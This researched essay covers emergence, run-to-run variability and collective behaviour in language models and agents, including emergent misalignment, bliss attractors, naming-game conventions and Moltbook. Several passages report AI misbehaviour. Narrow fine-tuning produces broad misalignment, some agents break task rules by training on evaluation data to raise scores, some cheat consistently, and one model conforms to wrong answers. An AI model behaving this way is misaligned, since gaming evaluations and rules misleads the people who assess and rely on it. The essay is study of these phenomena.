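Betley and colleagues use "emergent" in the sense of the 2022 definition. In the supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, they report that emergent misalignment is stronger in larger models and nearly absent in GPT-4o-mini. However, in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced it in models with only 0.5 billion parameters by using different training data, so there is no clear model size at which it begins.

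The effect fits the plain definition of emergence as a large-scale pattern that is missing from the description of the parts, because nothing in 6,000 pieces of flawed code mentions enslaving humans. The case for weak emergence is poor, since nobody has shown that the outcome can be found only by running the training, and Li and colleagues have found a partial shortcut.

It comes closest to meeting the strict definition that Krakauer and colleagues propose. A few internal features seem to control behaviour across many topics, and researchers have shown that altering these features changes the behaviour, which is better evidence than OthelloGPT provided. But a simple description that works for one set of training data and fails for another is not yet a general explanation, so "unexpected generalisation" is the safer name for now.

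The surprise is unusually well documented. Turner and colleagues report that experts surveyed before publication found the result highly unexpected.

### Predicting a model before training it

Developers can forecast a model's overall loss far better than its individual abilities. If the scoring argument is right, they might also forecast an ability by measuring per-token accuracy in small models with a large test, extending the trend, and calculating the score for whole answers. But this calculation magnifies errors in the per-token forecast. If developers forecast a per-token accuracy of 0.95, they should expect the model to get 60% of ten-token answers right. If the true accuracy turns out to be 0.93 or 0.97, the model will get 48% or 74% right.

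The loss thresholds that Du and colleagues found could help developers predict when a model will gain an ability, because developers can forecast when its loss will cross a known threshold. But they can only locate a threshold by training a model that crosses it, so the method works only for models trained after the first one with that ability.

Some of the most recent evidence about dispositions concerns fine-tuning. Li and colleagues could estimate before fine-tuning which prompts would draw the worst answers. The toxic persona feature sometimes revealed that a training procedure was causing misalignment before tests of the model's answers did. Both methods depend on knowing what kind of misbehaviour to look for, and in the goblin case OpenAI had no reason to look for that behaviour.

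## Why a single language agent's conduct varies and drifts

Training fixes a language model's weights, but two runs of an agent with the same model, instructions and tools can still take different steps on the same task, and one may succeed where the other fails. Some of this variation comes from chance, because a program draws random numbers. Some comes from complexity, meaning that the outcome follows from the rules and inputs but nobody can work it out beforehand. The rest comes from missing instructions, where whoever set the task left a choice open and different runs make it differently.

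### Random draws and rounding errors

At any temperature above 0, the program samples each token at random, so two runs soon diverge. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how soon this happens. They ran three language models in each of two agent programs on 500 real programming problems, ten times at each of two temperatures, for a total of 60,000 runs. For one agent at a temperature of 1, two runs on the same problem typically first differed at the fifth token.

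Setting the temperature to 0 removes the random draws, but an agent's runs still vary. At that setting, runs of the same agent typically first differed at token 56, and the share of problems it solved ranged from 18.2% to 21.4% over ten repeats. The change also cut the average share solved from 31.4% to 20.4%. Another model did about equally well at 0 and 0.2, so the benefit of random draws depends on the model.

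The remaining variation comes from rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,230 gives 1,234, which rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 does the same. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,230 + 8 rounds to 1,240.

A server usually processes several users' requests in a batch. The batch size affects how the server splits up its additions, and therefore their order. This changes the results only slightly, but it can swap the top two tokens when their scores are nearly equal.

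For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, Thinking Machines asked a large open model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of 0 and got 80 different answers. The answers all matched for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After the company rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of additions, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate test, the change increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 to 42 seconds.

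These differences come from complexity, since they involve no random draw. If all the server's users sent exactly the same requests again, it would give the same answers. But no user can see what the others are sending, so the answers look random to each of them, much as Nees's pseudo-random numbers did to anyone without the seed.

### Feedback, tools and vague goals

An agent's loop can turn small differences into large ones, because each action and its result become part of the text the model reads next. A similar kind of complexity made Langton's ant hard to predict, because it kept running into its own path.

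Bjarnason and colleagues traced two runs of an agent at a temperature of 0, in which the task was to add a feature to Django, a toolkit for building websites. Both runs began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning. In the first, the agent then planned to search for a particular piece of code. It searched a single file and eventually inserted the new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. In the second, the agent planned to check the source code in general. It searched a whole directory, examined the code more carefully and solved the problem.

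Two runs cannot prove that the wording at token 94 decided the outcome, since they could have diverged at many later points. Restarting the agent many times from each version of the sentence would be a better test.

Tools and a changing environment add variation from outside the model. A website may time out in one run and not in the next, which to the designer is chance. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models under similar conditions on general assistant tasks and simulated customer service. In some runs they made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and in others they changed date formats or the order of fields in a tool's replies. Most models did almost as well as they had without these changes.

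Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning did more damage, though the amount varied a lot between models. "End my plan" contains the same information as "cancel my subscription", so missing instructions cannot explain this. The effect is closer to sensitivity to the starting state.

An agent's conduct can vary between runs when its instructions leave details open. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) describes agents that ran 19 tasks ten times each. On a scale from 0 to 1, the sequence of tools they used had an average consistency of 0.87, compared with 0.69 for the details of each call, such as search terms, date formats and the phrasing of messages. A user who cares about the date format can specify it. Otherwise, sampling or rounding determines which format each run uses, so the missing instruction is only one of two causes of the difference.

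### What 99% reliability per step implies

The calculation for multi-token answers also applies to an agent's steps. If the steps are independent, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of getting 100 in a row right.

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | Practically zero |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
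| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

People often use this calculation to argue that agents cannot manage long tasks. It assumes that errors are independent and that a single error ruins the task, and both assumptions are usually wrong.

Errors tend to cluster in hard tasks. Suppose an agent makes no mistakes on half of its tasks and gets 2% of the steps wrong on the other half. Its average reliability per step is 99%. If each task takes 100 steps, the agent completes all the easy tasks and 13% of the hard ones, or about 57% overall. For a given average reliability, differences in difficulty between tasks always raise the average success rate above what the simple formula gives.

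Bjarnason and colleagues' results show this kind of clustering. One of their agents solved 34.4% of problems per attempt. If every problem had been equally hard and the attempts independent, five attempts would have solved about 88% of problems at least once and 0.5% every time. The actual figures were 52.9% and 15.5%. These figures are for whole attempts, not steps, but when an agent repeatedly fails to solve a problem, errors are presumably more likely at many of the steps involved.

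Errors can also cause more errors, as when an agent misreads a file and builds on the misreading. But agents can correct themselves. A coding agent can run its program, read the error message and try again. If it repairs nine errors out of ten, the rate of lasting errors falls from 1% to 0.1% per step, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. If it repairs only half, the chance is 61%. To repair an error, though, the agent has to notice it and be able to undo it, and it can't undo sending an email to the wrong person.

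The formula is therefore useful for showing how quickly small error rates build up, but it is a poor forecast for a real agent.

### How much repeated runs differ

In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) repeated one task far more often than most tests do. They gave agents a working program that predicted whether American flights would leave at least 15 minutes late, and asked them to improve it. The score was the probability that the program would rank a late flight above a punctual one, and the original program scored 0.715. Each of six combinations of agent program and model made 52 attempts, in containers whose only network connection was to the model, so changing websites could not have affected the results.

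The six averages ranged from 0.736 to 0.746, a gap of 0.0095. The standard deviation between runs of a typical combination was 0.0107, slightly more than that gap. Comparing two agent programs on the same model, with three runs of each, would have ranked the worse one higher in 28% to 44% of cases.

Every run that followed the rules improved on the original program, so an observer could have predicted that an agent would improve it but not by how much. Ten of the 312 runs broke written rules, for example by training on data meant only for evaluation. The seven highest scores all came from those ten runs, so instructions did not prevent all the important variation.

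Pass-or-fail tests can look steadier. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), a test of how well language models operate particle physics software, repeated 28 tasks five times with each of ten models. Comparable figures for two of the agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested follow from how often they solved a problem in all five attempts or in none:

| Test | Same result in all five attempts | Mixed results |
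|---|---|---|
| Particle physics software, ten models | 82.5% | 17.5% |
| Programming problems, Devstral-2 | 72.9% | 27.1% |
| Programming problems, DeepSWE-preview | 62.6% | 37.4% |

The tasks and models differ, so the table cannot show which field is more predictable. In all three cases, however, most results did not change, so agents are not simply random.

Rabanser and colleagues report low consistency in all 15 models they tested, with only small improvements in overall reliability over 24 months of releases. The scores are low partly because of the formula, which defines consistency as (2p − 1)² for a task that an agent completes in a share p of runs. An agent that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, but one that succeeds in four of five scores only 0.36. The scores are more informative for comparing models. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and Rabanser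 and colleagues suggest this is because larger models can solve a problem in more ways.

They also found that agents chose similar types of action in each run but varied the order. This fits the earlier finding that the order of tools was steadier than the details of each call, since in both studies the coarser description was more predictable.

A language agent can behave consistently and still be wrong. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) covers 8,000 runs, in which models took an average of 2.3 to 4.2 different sequences of actions per task. On hard tasks, models behaved consistently in 61 cases, and the scorer marked 52 of them wrong. About 30% of those 52 were correct answers in different wording, which leaves about 36 cases, or 60% of the 61, in which a model was consistently wrong.

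### Systematic and inconsistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, wanted to know whether AI models fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They split errors into bias, which repeated runs have in common, and variance, which differs from run to run:

error = bias² + variance

Their main measure is the share of the error that comes from variance.

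Suppose that an agent's code passes a single software test in a share p of runs, and count a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. The target is 1, so the average squared error is 1 − p. The average result, p, falls short of the target by 1 − p, so bias² is (1 − p)². The rest of the error is the variance, p(1 − p), so variance makes up a share p of the error.

| Runs that fail | Error | Bias² | Variance | Inconsistent share of the error |
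|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

Hägele and colleagues applied measures of this kind to exam questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 samples of each. The models included Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the inconsistent share became. Difficulty does not fully explain this, because the pattern also appeared between longer and shorter answers to the same question, and those answers were about equally accurate.

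In the Qwen3 family, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions but tended to make less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Averaging several answers reduced the variance roughly in proportion to the number of answers. An agent acting in the world can rarely use this remedy, because actions such as deleting a file can't be repeated and averaged.

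Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will probably look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a stable wrong goal. There are two reasons to be cautious about this conclusion. First, the measure counts rare failures as mostly inconsistent, however similar they are. If an agent cheats in the same way in 10% of its runs, the last row of the table attributes 90% of that error to variance, even though every failure serves the same end. Second, Hägele and colleagues believe that the training goals for their tasks were not seriously flawed. They accept that systematic error could come to dominate when a goal is badly specified, and specification gaming is such a case.

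### Drift towards attractors

Feedback can erase differences as well as enlarge them. It can draw a system's behaviour from many starting points towards the same state or theme, called an attractor. Anthropic described one in May 2025 in its system card for Claude Opus 4, a document about the model and its testing. When two copies of the model talked to each other with no task, their conversations tended to drift into what the company called a "spiritual bliss" attractor state.

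A researcher who set up such conversations recalls in Asterisk's *Claude Finds God* that basically all of them followed the same course, turning almost at once to consciousness and philosophy, then to escalating gratitude, and finally to something like bliss. According to the passage reprinted in Nautilus' *Why Are These AI Chatbots Blissing Out?*, nobody had intentionally trained the model to do this. Even in tests where the model had a specific task or role, it reached the bliss state within 50 turns in about 13% of interactions.

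A slight preference is enough to produce this drift. Suppose each reply moves a conversation a tenth of the remaining way towards a favourite theme. One reply makes little difference, but after 30 replies the conversation has covered 96% of the distance, wherever it began. In ordinary use, a person keeps introducing new material that moves the conversation away from the theme. When a model talks to itself, no one does this, and an open-ended instruction leaves the choice of topic to the model. The drift therefore comes from both complexity and missing instruction.

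The destination varies between models. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions* summarises an experiment with 200 conversations of 30 turns for each of seven Claude models:

| Model | Most common topic | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consciousness | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Consciousness | 35% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | The conversation itself | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Performativity | 46% |

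A model's conversations with itself therefore don't always end in bliss, and training presumably determines where they end. The figure for Opus 4 is also lower than one would expect from the researcher's recollection, perhaps because the opening instructions or the categories were different.

Repeated retelling has attractors too. Suppose that a program paraphrases a text, then paraphrases the result, and so on, at temperature 0 with exactly repeatable arithmetic. If the text's length is limited, the program must eventually enter a loop, for the same reason that Langton's ant would if it stayed inside a finite area. Showing that the loop is short or starts soon takes an experiment. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites one from February 2025 that reports "attractor cycles" in successive paraphrasing.

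Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* compares the bliss conversations to games of Chinese whispers with AI art, which usually end in grotesque caricatures of Black people. Loops that alternate between pictures and captions can settle on stock motifs for a further reason. A caption leaves out most of a picture, so the image generator has to fill the gaps, probably with whatever usually goes with such a caption. The next caption describes those details, and anything unusual that the first caption omitted is lost.

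### Less variety after post-training

Kirk and colleagues found that post-training on human feedback can help a model handle new kinds of input while making its outputs less varied (cited in Song and Zhu, 2026, *Potential emergence in LLM agents*).

The mathematics of a common training method shows why. The method rewards good answers but penalises the model for moving too far from its original probabilities. Suppose that answer j has an original probability Q_j and a reward R_j, and that β sets the strength of the penalty. Training looks for new probabilities T_j that make this quantity as large as possible:

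Σ_j T_j R_j − β Σ_j T_j ln(T_j / Q_j)

The new probabilities must add up to 1. The solution is:

T_j = Q_j exp(R_j / β) / Σ_k Q_k exp(R_k / β)

If the answers are equally likely at first, this is the temperature formula with rewards in place of scores and β in place of the temperature. A weak penalty therefore works like a low temperature and can concentrate probability on the best answer even when the rewards differ only modestly. With three such answers and rewards of 1, 0.75 and 0.5, halving β from 0.25 to 0.125 raises the best answer's probability from 67% to 87%.

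An agent can therefore write in a monotonous style and still act unpredictably. Suppose training has given the top token a probability of 99.9% at every step. The text would look uniform, but over 1,000 tokens the model would still choose a different token at least once in 63% of runs. One such choice may send an agent to a different file. Readers also see a stylistic habit, such as OpenAI's goblins, in many answers, whereas a change in conduct may occur once in a long task and determine the outcome.

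### Predicting patterns without predicting single runs

Song and Zhu tested whether the training formula can predict how an agent's choices change. They used Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, and two tasks.

In the first task, the model chose which safety test to run next on an imaginary AI office assistant. Each test put a malicious instruction in either an email or a document, relied on either time pressure or claimed authority, and tried to make the assistant either draft a message or send one. These choices give eight tests, and the model could move from any test to any other. In the second task, the model chose the next step in checking a physics problem about heat passing through a wall. The 12 steps formed a ring, and from each one the model could move to the two nearest on either side.

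The experiment treated each test or step as a "state" and worked as follows:

1. Tell the model which state it is in, list the permitted next states, and ask for a single letter.
2. Collect 4,096 answers and count how often the model chooses each next state.
3. Do the same for every state. This gives 56 transition probabilities in the first task and 48 in the second.
4. Train the model with rewards that depend only on the state it chooses, then measure the probabilities again. Repeat for eight rounds.
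5. Use the formula to calculate how much each probability should have changed, and compare that with the measured change.

The correlation between predicted and measured changes was 0.76 for the safety tests and 0.89 for the physics problem. Squaring these figures shows that a straight line through the predictions would account for about 58% and 79% of the variation in the measured changes.

The formula assumes that training reaches the ideal solution, but the actual training moved the probabilities only about a third as far as that solution implied. Song and Zhu corrected for this with one scale factor per task, fitted to measurements from the same training, so the predictions were not pure forecasts.

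Song and Zhu also found that training organised the model's choices into a kind of landscape. They gave every state a height, calculated from the transition probabilities without using the rewards, so that the model tended to move downhill. As training went on, the heights matched the balance between forward and backward moves more closely, with the correlation reaching 0.78 in the first task. When they added a large reward that depended on the route as well as the destination, the correlation fell to 0.46, even though the model still learned to earn more reward.

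The title's "potential emergence" refers to this landscape, which physicists call a potential. There is little reason to call it emergent in the sense of an unstated large-scale pattern, because the rewards already ranked the destinations. The result is more interesting because it separates predicting how often a state will occur across many samples from predicting what will happen in a single run. If the formula correctly gives one next state a probability of 67%, the observed share in 4,096 samples will be within about 1.5 percentage points of that figure 95% of the time. A prediction that a single run will produce that state will still be wrong about one time in three.

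Both tasks were much simpler than an agent's ordinary work. Song and Zhu chose the states in advance, and every valid answer was a letter from a short list. They also reset the model to a given state before each choice, so they never measured its behavior over a long task in which the results of its actions affected what it did next. Training on the safety tests had almost no effect on the physics task, so the landscape was specific to one list of options. Anyone using the method on a real coding agent would first have to decide which of its many possible searches and edits count as the same state.

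## What arises when many language agents interact

When language agents interact, each one's output becomes part of the text that the others read. A group can therefore develop patterns that nobody told any agent to produce. In experiments, groups of agents have settled on a shared vocabulary without a leader. Agents on a social network for agents seemed to found a religion.

Agents can also look coordinated without influencing one another. They may be copies of the same model, people may be telling them what to write, or their instructions may already contain the result. In one experiment, groups of agents had to agree on a letter, and when the whole alphabet was available they always settled on A. Each agent already had a strong bias toward A before interacting with the others, and that bias was enough to explain the agreement.

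As with simulated flocks, researchers can check language agents by reading their instructions for any mention of the pattern and by stopping them from influencing one another. With language agents, researchers also need to test each agent alone to see what it learned in training, and to find out which messages a person prompted.

### The naming game

The letter experiment was a version of the naming game, which Luc Steels introduced in 1995 to study how a vocabulary can arise without anyone in charge. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) used language models as the players in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, which *Science Advances* published in 2025. The main version works like this:

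1. Create 24 agents from the same model, each with an empty memory.
2. Pick two of them at random.
3. Give each agent the rules, a list of ten letters in random order, and a record of its last five games.
4. Each agent picks a letter without seeing the other's choice.
5. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points. If they differ, both lose 50.
6. Add the result to both records and pick another pair.

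The prompt describes a two-player game and instructs each agent to maximise its own points. It never mentions a group, and no agent gets a reward for group-wide agreement.

Two agents that choose at random from ten letters match only one time in ten, but every group eventually settled on a single letter. Three of the four models did so within 15 rounds of play across the group, while the oldest, Llama 2, took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also agreed. The rules describe pairs and points, but the result is a common vocabulary. The design, observation and surprise test checks for this kind of difference between a system's rules and its behavior.

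### Where the collective bias comes from

The winning letter varied from run to run, but some letters won more often than others. This happened even with models whose first choices showed no significant preference. Flint Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias, and they used a simpler game with two names, Q and M, to trace its origin.

A Llama 3.1 agent with an empty memory chose M 50.8% of the time, which is too close to half to count as a preference. After one game, it nearly always repeated a name that had matched and switched after a mismatch. The two names were still about equally likely overall. The bias appeared in the third game, and it is easiest to see in agents that had failed twice:

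| What the agent remembers | Chance that it chooses M next |
|---|---|
| It played Q against M, then M against Q | 55% |
| It played M against Q, then Q against M | 85% |

These memories are mirror images, so the percentages would add up to 100 if the agent treated the names alike, but they add up to 140. The chance of choosing M averaged 56% over the eight most likely memories. Agents then met M more often in successful games, which made them more likely to use it again.

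Describing the bias as absent in single agents is therefore slightly misleading, because a single agent shows it when given certain memories, though not in its first choice. The interaction still matters because it determines which memories the agents have and turns a small imbalance into an agreement. A version of Llama 3.1 without fine-tuning showed a similar bias, so post-training does not seem to be the cause.

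### Minorities that overturn a convention

Once a group had agreed on one name, Flint Ashery and colleagues introduced agents that always gave the other name. The whole group switched if there were enough of these committed agents, and otherwise stayed in a mixed state.

The share of committed agents required depended heavily on the model and on which name the group had adopted. Some groups of Llama 3.1 agents needed none, because they abandoned the weaker name by themselves. In other groups, the share ranged from 2% (one agent out of 48) to 67% (16 out of 24, a majority). Experiments with people have put the threshold at about 25%.

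### The data-leakage objection

Barrie and Törnberg (2025) doubt that these conventions are spontaneous. The title of their paper, *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, states their main objection. Data leakage means that a model has already seen the answers to a test during training. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Research on coordination games is probably in the models' training data.
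2. Models recognise the game. Barrie and Törnberg showed the set-up to 14 models, ten times each. Most identified it as a coordination game and knew that the best move after a match is to repeat it. Many could also predict that the players would converge.
3. A model that recognises the game could simply reproduce what published research reports about it.
4. The experiment would look the same in either case, so it cannot show that the agents organised themselves.

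Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli point out in their 2025 *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that the models were describing a game between two players. When they asked models whether the game involved one opponent or a whole population, every answer was one opponent. Sticking with the first name that matches is a good strategy for two players, but in a group it would prevent agreement because different pairs would stick with different names. The agents must therefore have adapted to the partners they met. Knowledge of the game also gives no reason to prefer the name Q or M, and does not explain why a group would give up a name that was working.

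The reply successfully counters the idea that the agents were acting out a known ending, because training data cannot easily explain why groups of the same model, starting from the same state, end up with different names. Leakage remains a good explanation of the agents' strategy. An agent that repeats a name after a match and switches after a mismatch may well have learned to do so from text about games or other accounts of people cooperating. Barrie and Törnberg note that people are affected in a similar way, since economics students are more likely to reach the predicted outcome in coordination games.

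Barrie and Törnberg also object that agreement is trivial because the simulation code makes agents keep only the name that last matched. Flint Ashery and colleagues answer that this rule is a standard part of the game, and that the puzzle is how pairs with different names reach a single one. A later study from the same team provides a better answer, because its agents forgot only their oldest game, and only when their memory was full. Nearly all groups of agents still agreed.

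Disguising a familiar game may not rule out leakage from training data. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) discusses a simulation of the El Farol Bar problem, a well-known puzzle in which people want to visit a bar only when it is not too crowded. GPT-4o agents began using shared hashtags, and some left the bar "for the collective good". Shortening the name to "Bar" did not change their behaviour, but the model could still have recognised the structure of the problem.

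### Why larger groups are more predictable

The later study, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025), used four models and 11 pairs of words, such as "her" and "his", from a test for social stereotypes. Running a live model for every move in a very large group would be impractical, so the researchers listed every memory an agent could have (1,365 for two words and five games). They recorded each model's probability of choosing each word given each memory, then simulated agents that drew their choices from these probabilities. In smaller groups, the simulations closely matched live models.

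Interaction could strengthen or reverse an agent's initial preference, or create one where there was none. Single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", for example, but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Qwen and Phi groups settled on "her" and GPT and Llama groups on "his", although single agents from all four models had nearly the same initial preferences.

As groups grew, they settled on one particular word more often. In GPT groups choosing between "White" and "African", the share of runs that settled on "African" rose from 63% to 72%, then 98%, then 100%. Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement settled on the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

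A simplified example shows why size has this effect. Suppose that every agent picks the favoured word with a probability of 55%, and the group adopts whichever word gets more votes:

| Agents | Chance that the favoured word wins |
|---|---|
| 5 | 59% |
| 25 | 69% |
| 101 | 84% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% |

A few chance choices can make the less preferred word win in a small group, but in a large group such choices almost cancel out and the shared preference decides the result. Real groups interact over many rounds instead of voting once, but early luck matters less in larger groups for much the same reason.

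For very large groups, Flint and colleagues could replace the simulated agents with equations. Let x_k be the share of agents that have memory k, and let P_k(i, j) be the chance that an agent with memory i ends up with memory k after meeting one with memory j. Then:

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j)

The first term counts agents that leave memory k when they play again, and the second counts those that enter it. Each of the 1,365 memories has one equation, regardless of the group's size. The equations also show which agreements are stable. They correctly account for two word pairs, "old"/"young" and "less"/"more", on which large Llama groups never agreed.

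Large groups of language agents are a poor example of weak emergence, because someone who has measured a single agent's responses can predict the behavior of a million agents without simulating them. The group's behavior may still surprise anyone who looked only at the agent's first choice.

### How the network changes the result

In all these experiments, any agent could meet any other. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) used the same stored probabilities but limited who could meet whom. In one network, every agent had four fixed partners. In another, most agents had few partners and a small number, called hubs, had many. The groups had 1,000 to 100,000 agents.

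For three of the four models, agents agreed fastest when any two could meet. When each agent had four fixed partners instead, agreement on one pair of words took about 12 times as long. In 40 of 42 combinations of model and word pair, the same word won most runs on every network. Both exceptions involved GPT. In one, "she" beat "he" in 95% of runs with 1,000 agents, and in every run with more, when any two agents could meet. With four fixed partners per agent, "he" won 71% of runs with 1,000 agents and all runs with 100,000.

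The clearest evidence that interaction matters came from Llama groups using the word pair "young" and "old". None of the runs reached agreement when any two agents could meet, but all of them did when each agent had four fixed partners. When Passaro and colleagues kept the number of partners the same but reshuffled them before every game, the groups again failed to agree. The agents' probabilities and instructions had not changed, so lasting contact between neighbours must have made the difference.

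A committed minority was most effective when it occupied the hubs. In the network with the largest differences between agents, the median minority needed to overturn a convention was 3% of the group when placed at the hubs, 16% when placed at random and 35% when placed among the least connected agents. These figures are not estimates for real groups of agents, because they come from simulated agents choosing between two words, and Llama's results differed from the usual pattern in several respects.

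### A norm or a forced outcome

Agreement on a name looks like a social norm, but a group can behave uniformly for other reasons. Anagnou and Salge propose three tests that avoid any assumption about what goes on inside the agents:

1. **Regularity:** does the behaviour become more uniform across the group?
2. **Social maintenance:** does the regularity depend on the agents' power to reward or punish one another, either now or earlier in the group's history?
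3. **Multiple outcomes:** do repeated runs from similar conditions settle on different behaviours?

Animals that all drink from the only water source in a dry landscape fail the second test. High-speed trading firms fail the third. Each firm's speed affects its rivals' profits, but competition always pushes them towards the same result, the fastest trading that technology allows. Pricing algorithms in a 2020 experiment behaved more like a society with norms. They punished price cuts with temporary price wars, and the prices they settled on differed across 1,000 runs with identical settings.

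Small groups in the naming game pass all three tests, but they pass the third only weakly because some names win so often. Groups above the size threshold fail the third test. Anagnou and Salge conclude that whether a convention counts as a norm can depend on the number of agents, even when the model and instructions are the same.

They also point out that the experimenters supplied the reward. The naming game shows that agents can maintain a norm when they get points for matching, but not which norms they would develop if nobody gave them a goal.

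Shared training can produce something that resembles a norm without any interaction. In one experiment that Anagnou and Salge discuss, a model read the same wrong answer from several participants and often abandoned its own correct one. The other participants were only lines of text, so they could not reward or punish it. The model had presumably learned to conform from text written by people, for whom conformity has social consequences.

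### Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site where only AI agents were supposed to post, opened in late January 2026. It had none of the naming game's controls and gave agents no points for agreeing. Within three days, more than 150,000 agents had registered. Their posts included claims to be conscious, manifestos against humanity, and announcements of a religion called Crustafarianism. Many commentators took these as signs of a new kind of machine society.

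Most agents ran on OpenClaw, a program that wakes an agent at regular intervals and gives it a list of tasks. People had a great deal of influence over what the agents did. According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), owners wrote files that set their agents' beliefs, personality and rules for posting. Security researchers found that about 17,000 human accounts operated the 1.5 million agents that the site claimed to have. The news site 404 Media found that a person could also post directly under any agent's name.

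In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li (2026) tried to separate human from autonomous activity using only the times of posts. Li reasoned that an agent following its schedule posts regularly, while a person prompts an agent at irregular times. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their average. Gaps of 4, 4, 4.5 and 3.5 hours give about 0.1, while gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours, which have the same average, give about 1.4. Li classed agents below 0.5 as autonomous and agents above 1 as human-influenced.

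Of the 9,838 agents that had posted at least five times, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure, 54.8% were human-influenced, and the rest were in between. The remaining 82% of all agents had posted too little to classify.

### How far posting times can be trusted

An agent can post irregularly without help from a person. Suppose it checks the site every four hours and posts on a random half of its visits. Its coefficient of variation is the square root of 1 − 0.5, or 0.71, which puts it in the ambiguous group. The coefficient would fall below 0.5 only if the agent posted on more than three-quarters of its visits.

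A larger problem is that the schedule changed during the two weeks that Li studied. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Moltbook shortened the interval between visits from four hours to 30 minutes on 5 February. An agent that followed its schedule perfectly might have 20 gaps of four hours followed by 100 gaps of half an hour. Its coefficient of variation would be 1.2, and Li's method would class it as human-influenced. The agents that Li classed as autonomous made a median of 11.3 posts a day, although a four-hour schedule allows only six visits a day.

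Li's main check on the method uses an outage that began on 31 January, when a security breach took Moltbook offline. When the site returned on 3 February, every agent needed new credentials. (The paper puts the outage at 44 hours, but the times it lists are nearly 68 hours apart.) Among agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall by one of Li's counts and 54.8% by another. Li concludes that people returned first and brought their agents with them.

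Another result in the paper weakens this otherwise good evidence. Li reports that the share of regular posters rose to 47.9% in the days after the restart, and explains the rise by saying that scheduled agents needed no reconfiguring and came back before people did. This explanation and the earlier one cannot both be right. The paper has no set of posts known to come from people or from agents acting alone, so readers cannot tell from it how often the method is wrong.

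### The six viral phenomena

Li traced six of Moltbook's best-known themes to the first account that posted about each, and compared how common they were before and after the outage:

| Theme | Timing of the first account | Fall in share after the restart | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims of consciousness | Irregular | 2.5 times | Human-driven |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9 times | Human-driven |
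| Promotion of cryptocurrency | Irregular | 2.5 times | Human-driven |
| Manifestos against humanity | Mixed | 7.2 times | Human-driven |
| Talk of "my human" | Not classified | 3.9 times | Suggested by the site |
| A secret language | Not classified | 1.6 times | Unclear |

None of the four began with a clearly autonomous account, which Li treats as an important result. But few accounts were autonomous by Li's measure, so four drawn at random from all the classified accounts would have a 51% chance of including no autonomous ones.

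The falls after the restart are also hard to interpret. Li says the human-driven themes fell because they needed people to keep them going. But "my human" came from the site's own instructions, which suggested sharing "something you helped your human with today", and it fell further than three of the four themes Li attributes to people.

Shared training may also explain the posts about consciousness. Copies of some Claude models drift towards that subject when they talk to each other without a task, so agents could have produced such posts even if no person started the theme. The viral posts cannot be taken as proof of a machine society, because people could easily have written or requested them, but the evidence does not show that people were behind most of them.

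The evidence of human manipulation is much stronger for comments. Four accounts produced about a third of all the comments that Li collected, nearly all on 5 February. When two or more of these accounts commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart, which suggests that a single script ran all four.

### Interaction without influence

A group of agents can develop something of its own even if humans wrote each agent, as long as the agents change one another. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) looked for such changes by measuring whether an agent's posts shifted in meaning over time, using a language tool that places texts with similar meanings close together.

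The average content of the site stabilized within days, but not because agents grew more alike. Individual agents changed little between the first and second halves of their posting history, and the most active changed least. Agents were as likely to move away from the site's average as towards it.

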